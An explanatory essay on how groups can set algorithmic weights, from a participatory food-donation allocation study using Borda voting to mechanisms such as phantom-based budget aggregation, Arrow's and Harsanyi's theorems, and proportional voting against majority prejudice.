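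Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every session, 10 preferred the model fitted to their answers and 5 preferred their own rules. On 50 new pairs, the fitted models predicted between 56 and 94 percent of a person's choices.

One staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her choices between pairs put more weight on travel time. She said the pairs made her think about daily operations, while the rules made her think about ideals. She kept the model based on her choices. Another participant kept his own rules because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. He did so even though his rules predicted only 76 percent of his choices and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. Both positions are reasonable, so the weights can depend on how a system asks people about their values.

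### Counting the models' votes

For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In each ranking, a recipient gets one point for every recipient ranked below it. With 100 recipients, the first gets 99 points, the second 98, and the last none.

In this invented example, a pantry, a shelter and an after-school club could all take a donation. Everyone in a group agrees, which keeps the count short.

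| Group | Votes | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Donors | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total if each group has one vote | | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the votes shown | | 103 | 108 | 89 |

The club wins if the groups count equally. With the votes in the second column, which the researchers used, the shelter wins and the club comes last. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win with 46 votes.

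The Borda count is also fairly robust to errors in the models. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the system's designers, says that prediction errors are unlikely to swap two options whose Borda scores are far enough apart. Errors are more likely to reverse a narrow result like 108 to 103.

### Whose vote counts for how much

The researchers asked participants how much influence each group should have. All but one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers used the average of the participants' answers.

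| Group | Participants | Share if every person counted equally | Share used | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipients | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

So one employee had as many votes as five recipient organizations. Participants justified this by saying that the staff run the service and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last because donors have no part in the process once the food has left.

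These shares are weights too, so someone has to choose them, just as someone has to choose the weight on travel time. Someone had to decide that there were four groups, that their shares should add up to 100, and that each share should be the average of what participants proposed. Only 2 of the 15 people who completed every session were donors, so the groups were unevenly represented in setting the shares. Still, the shares were explicit and open to discussion, whereas in the public exercise on donor lungs a group's influence depended on how many of its members took part.

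The reason for favouring staff is also only partly convincing. Knowing how the service works qualifies staff to predict whether a volunteer will accept a long drive, but it qualifies them less well to decide how much a long drive should matter compared with a poor neighbourhood. This mattered in practice because staff models gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to anything else, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly. Seeing this made one volunteer trust the charity less, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

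### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the combined vote on 1,760 real donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in this table measures inequality. It is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organization gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
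| Share of donations going to the less-served half of organizations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The vote spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. The dispatchers' choices were therefore not Pareto-optimal on these measures, at least in the simulation. But the simulation checked only whether an organization accepted that type of food and would be open for long enough. A real dispatcher also has to find an organization that answers the phone and has room in its fridge.

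The results don't show that voting caused the improvement. The researchers also tested random choice, which reached a Gini index of 32, so almost any method that doesn't rely on a busy person's memory would spread donations more evenly. Unlike the vote, random choice would not favour poor areas. A formula written by the staff alone might have favoured them too, but the researchers did not test one. The case for the vote therefore depends more on why people accepted it than on these figures.

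### What participants thought and what the charity uses

Participants generally found the process fair and said it made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Some liked that the Borda count gave every organization a score. Staff also learned that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mainly about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether large organizations should come first.

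These reactions come from a small group of volunteers whom the researchers had interviewed for up to a year. One donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the people building it, a reason that someone who only receives its decisions would not have.

Participants wanted a human dispatcher to make the final choice, so the researchers built the system to show the dispatcher 12 recommendations, with their Borda scores and each group's average ranking. Lee and colleagues planned to test it in daily use, but there is no sign that the voting version was ever used to run the service. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) describes it as a proof of concept, and Procaccia's 2026 lecture still reports its performance on historical data.

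The charity does use a simpler ranker. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes "Suggested Nonprofits", a tool that removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close or haven't received a donation for a while. The developers credit research with Min Kyung Lee for identifying the factors, but describe no vote. They left out local food insecurity because the available data did not cover all the areas they serve. In *People Over Algorithms*, written for the same organization, Ridge reports that the least-served quarter of sites have doubled the deliveries they receive since the tool appeared. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect general growth or sites recovering from an unusually quiet period.

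The study may thus have influenced which factors the charity considers without giving participants lasting control over the weights. The published description of the tool includes no way for volunteers to vote again if they change their minds about, for example, long drives.

### Voting on a weight directly

A group could skip the individual models and vote on the weights directly. Suppose three people want the first of two objectives to have a weight of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. The mean is 0.47. If the third person asks for 0 instead, the mean falls to 0.43, closer to the 0.1 they want. Everyone who expects to be far from the mean has the same reason to exaggerate.

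The median, the middle value, stays at 0.5. The third person is already below it, so asking for less changes nothing, and asking for more than 0.5 would move the result away from what they want. But the median can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. If 51 people want 0.9 and 49 want 0.1, the median is 0.9 and the mean is about 0.51.

The mean also depends on the units. Suppose one person wants weights of 0.75 on engagement and 0.25 on trustworthiness, and another wants the reverse. Their average weights the two objectives equally. An engineer then rates trustworthiness from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 and converts both people's weights so that each person's ranking stays the same. The first person's weights become 0.86 and 0.14, and the second's become 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging these gives 0.63 and 0.37, which in the old units means that trustworthiness counts about 18 percent more than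 engagement, even though neither person's preferences changed. With two objectives and an odd number of voters, the median avoids this problem because the person in the middle is the same in any units.

The median protects against exaggeration only if people like a weight less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. People who care about the resulting order may not feel that way. In the earlier example, the balanced post B comes second if the weight on engagement is below 0.43 or above 0.57, and last in between. Someone who wants B as high as possible prefers both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5. If two others vote for 0.5 and 0.7, this person does better by asking for 0.8, which makes the median 0.7, than by asking for 0.3, which leaves it at 0.5. A group that votes on weights should therefore see the rankings those weights produce, even under a rule that is supposed to reward honesty.

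### When the medians don't add up

With three objectives, taking the median vote for each weight can fail by setting every weight to zero. This happens if three people vote (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

In less extreme cases, a company could divide each median by their total, but then people can again gain by misreporting. Suppose one person wants (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the others vote (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0). If the first person votes honestly, the medians are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 after division. If that person votes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the result is about (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), and its total difference from what they want falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

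Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solve this problem for voters dividing a public budget. Weights that must add up to 1 pose the same mathematical problem. Their method adds artificial votes, which they call phantoms. In the version they call "independent markets", it works as follows:

1. For n voters, add n + 1 phantom votes to each objective, all starting at zero.
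2. Raise the phantoms together, keeping them evenly spaced at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, with none going above 1.
3. For each objective, take the median of the real votes and the phantoms.
4. Stop raising t when the medians add up to 1.

For the three people who each want a single objective, this happens when t is 1/3 and the phantoms are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On each objective, the three people's votes and the four phantoms, in order, are 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The middle value is 1/3, so each objective gets a third of the weight.

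The second example comes from Freeman and colleagues and has less extreme votes:

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third person | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Separate medians | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Independent markets | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The separate medians add up to 1.1. Under independent markets, t stops at 0.2 and the weights add up to 1. If the third person exaggerates and votes (1, 0, 0), the result does not change, but the mean for the first objective would rise to 0.50.

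Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under any rule in this family. At first, a false vote can only move the medians away from what the voter wants. The phantoms then shift until the weights add up to 1 again, which can at most offset the voter's loss. The proof assumes that people judge a result by adding up its differences from their ideal weights, so it doesn't cover the person who wants B near the top.

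When each person wants only one objective, the independent markets mechanism also splits the weight in proportion to the number of people who want each. If six people want only the first, three only the second and one only the third, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The result of independent markets may not be Pareto-optimal. If one person votes (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another votes (0.8, 0, 0.2), the rule gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both asked for 0.8 on the first objective and got 0.6, and both would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). It would be hard to explain to them why the rule lowered a weight they agreed on. Placing the phantoms differently can keep each weight between the lowest and highest votes, but the result may still not be Pareto-optimal. Freeman and colleagues show that only one rule in the family is always Pareto-optimal when there are enough objectives. It minimizes the total distance from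 everyone's votes and gives little protection to minorities. If 100 people want only the first objective and 99 want only the second, the first gets all the weight.

De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, later found other rules that discourage misreporting. They also proved that the same limits on fairness apply to any such rule that treats all voters and all objectives alike and whose result doesn't jump when votes change slightly. A group has to decide whether it cares more about proportional shares or about never missing a result that everyone prefers. Proportional shares seem more important for setting a feed's weights, because a rule that can give 49 percent of users no influence would be hard for them to accept.

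### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The shelter won the vote on the donation by 108 to 103 over the pantry, with the club last. If the club closes for the day and the same people rank the remaining two, the staff and donors prefer the pantry, which wins by 57 votes to 43. Removing the club reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either.

Comparing the options in pairs does not help, because the majorities form a cycle. The pantry beats the shelter by 57 to 43, the shelter beats the club by 65 to 35, and the club beats the pantry by 54 to 46.

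The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule based on rankings avoids such trouble entirely. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
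- No single person's ranking always decides the group's ranking.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as the closed club shows. The list of candidates can therefore affect which one wins, so whoever decides which organizations are eligible has some power over the result. The charity can reduce that power by fixing the eligibility rules in advance.

Despite Arrow's theorem, groups can still make decisions, and some voting rules are better than others. The theorem doesn't apply to every kind of vote. When people vote on a single weight and like a value less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters the median favourite beats every other value. The theorem also covers only rules based solely on rankings. A ranking shows that a volunteer prefers the pantry to the shelter, but not whether the difference is two minutes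 of driving or an hour. Rules that use such information can avoid Arrow's result.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up utilities

One such rule gives each person's satisfaction with an outcome a number, called a utility, and adds up the numbers. In 1955 John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gave an argument for this that starts from choices under risk. It has three premises:

1. Each person's choices between gambles follow certain rules of consistency, so that the person acts as if maximizing the average utility expected from a gamble.
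2. The group's choices between gambles follow the same rules.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a1·u1 + a2·u2 + ... + an·un

The formula is the same as a ranker's, with people in place of objectives. If the group also prefers whatever everyone prefers, none of the weights needs to be negative. But the theorem does not determine how large each person's weight should be.

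That requires someone to compare utilities between people. Suppose Ana gives feed X a utility of 10 and feed Y 0, while Ben gives X 0 and Y 5. With equal weights, X wins by 10 to 5. If all of Ben's utilities are multiplied by 3, they still describe the same choices between gambles, but Y wins by 15 to 10. Ben's choices don't show which scale is right, just as a trustworthiness score doesn't show how many predicted replies it is worth.

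A common solution is to score everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. This treats people equally in one sense, but it gives a volunteer who would mildly prefer a shorter drive as much influence as a shelter that would otherwise have no dinner to serve. Any decision about the food favours one of them, so refusing to compare them doesn't avoid the problem. Most people would be confident that the shelter's need is greater, but such comparisons are much less certain for users who disagree about how much outrage a feed should contain.

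The second premise is also open to doubt. Suppose two pantries are equally needy and there is one donation. Giving it to the first, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all have the same expected total utility. Yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967. A ranker that only adds utilities would not rank the coin toss higher, and a rule for breaking ties could send the food to the same pantry every time.

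### Recommenders that borrow from elections

Some researchers use election methods inside a ranker to divide influence among objectives. *Towards Results-level Proportionality for Multi-objective Recommender Systems* (2022), by Ladislav Peška and a co-author, addresses the gap between an objective's weight and its presence in the results.

Peška's approach lets a designer or user ask for results that are, say, 60 percent relevance, 30 percent diversity and 10 percent novelty. An algorithm modelled on how elections divide seats among parties then fills the list one item at a time. In a simple version with ten places, relevance would fill six, diversity three and novelty one. The actual method is based on how much each item would add to every objective, so an item that is both relevant and new can count towards both. The shares are much easier to understand than weights, and a user could check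 them by looking at the list. But they are accurate only if all the objectives measure quality on the same scale, so someone still has to decide how much novelty is worth a given amount of relevance.

*Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (2022), by Robin Burke and colleagues, assigns a software agent to each fairness goal. When a user arrives, the system chooses which agents take part based on which goals have recently fallen behind and which suit that user. A voting rule then combines those agents' preferences with the ordinary recommendations. Suppose a lending site wants 20 percent of its recommendations to go to farm loans, but only 12 percent have recently done so. The agent for farm loans would take part until the share recovered. A fixed weight would keep pushing farm loans up the list even after the site had met its goal.

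This design can handle several definitions of fairness at once, which is useful when borrowers, lenders and the site disagree about what is fair. But the voters are goals that the site's staff wrote, so the vote doesn't give borrowers any control. Staff also choose the voting rule and how many votes the ordinary recommendations get. Arrow's theorem applies here too if the ballots contain only rankings.

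### When the majority is prejudiced

The strongest reason to worry about combining people's judgements is that the majority may be unfair to a minority. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Their answers favoured, among others, people of high social status. Other researchers proposed fitting weights to each person's answers and averaging those weights to guide the car. Averaging would remove some random errors but not a prejudice that most people share.

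Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging people's weights can fail a minority even without prejudice. They imagine two groups, each with its own set of weights, and count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. In their model, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes when the groups are further apart. A minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of disputes if the groups disagree on half of all pairs of options, but only about one in eight if they disagree on five-sixths of pairs. The most extreme cases require some people to give an objective a negative weight, as users could do with the sliders for 19 values.

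If the groups misreport their weights to gain influence, the result is worse. The majority can always choose a false report that makes the average match the weights it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach an equilibrium, where no group can gain by changing its report. Taking the median instead of the average would discourage lying, but the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone were honest.

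Lee and colleagues thought that participants in the food project had little chance to use such tactics, because nobody could predict how a model would affect hundreds of future donations. This argument is less convincing for recipient organizations. A large pantry knows it will still be large next month, so a model that rewards size would keep helping it. But with only 3 votes in 100, one pantry could not gain much.

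One remedy is to choose a person at random for each decision and follow that person's weights. A minority of 30 percent then gets its way in about 30 percent of disputes, and nobody gains by lying. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else, and they are right about a single important decision. Chance matters far less over thousands of small decisions about deliveries, because each group's share of the decisions approaches its share of the voters.

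Chandak and colleagues achieve a similar balance without a lottery, using proportional voting rules. If 51 percent of voters always agree, ordinary majority voting gives them every decision. Under proportional rules, 30 percent of voters who always agree should get at least 30 percent of decisions. Suppose ten people vote on ten deliveries, with seven always choosing the nearest recipient and three the neediest. In one method, each person starts with 1 credit, and each delivery uses 1 credit, split equally among its supporters. The seven each spend 1/7 of a credit per delivery, so they run out after seven deliveries, and the neediest recipients get the last three. Another method spreads out the minority's turns and would give them the third delivery.

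The researchers also tested proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each country and let the models vote. When the countries' preferences differed, this gave much more equal results than a single model trained on everyone's answers. But a country's model can still hide disagreements within the country.

Proportional rules work well against the problem of permanent losers, but they only partly address prejudice. A group that makes up 10 percent of voters may win 10 percent of decisions and still be treated unfairly in the rest. The rules also guarantee prejudiced voters their share of decisions. If most participants in the food project distrusted organizations that serve homeless people, guaranteeing those organizations a few deliveries would not make the other decisions fair.

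Preventing that requires limits on what people can vote for. Lee and colleagues left addresses and types of organization out of the comparisons because these might reveal clients' race, gender or age and invite biased answers. This is sensible, but income and neighbourhood poverty can still stand in for race, so someone also needs to check which groups receive the food. Discussion before the vote may change some minds, but the people the prejudice would harm shouldn't have to depend on it.

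Such limits take some decisions away from voters, and whoever sets them may be prejudiced too. But leaving the choice to experts or staff has the same weakness, and the dispatchers' habits had already left half of the organizations with about 5 percent of the donations. A written model at least makes a bias easier to find, because anyone with access can change one fact about a recipient, run the vote again and see whether the food goes somewhere else.
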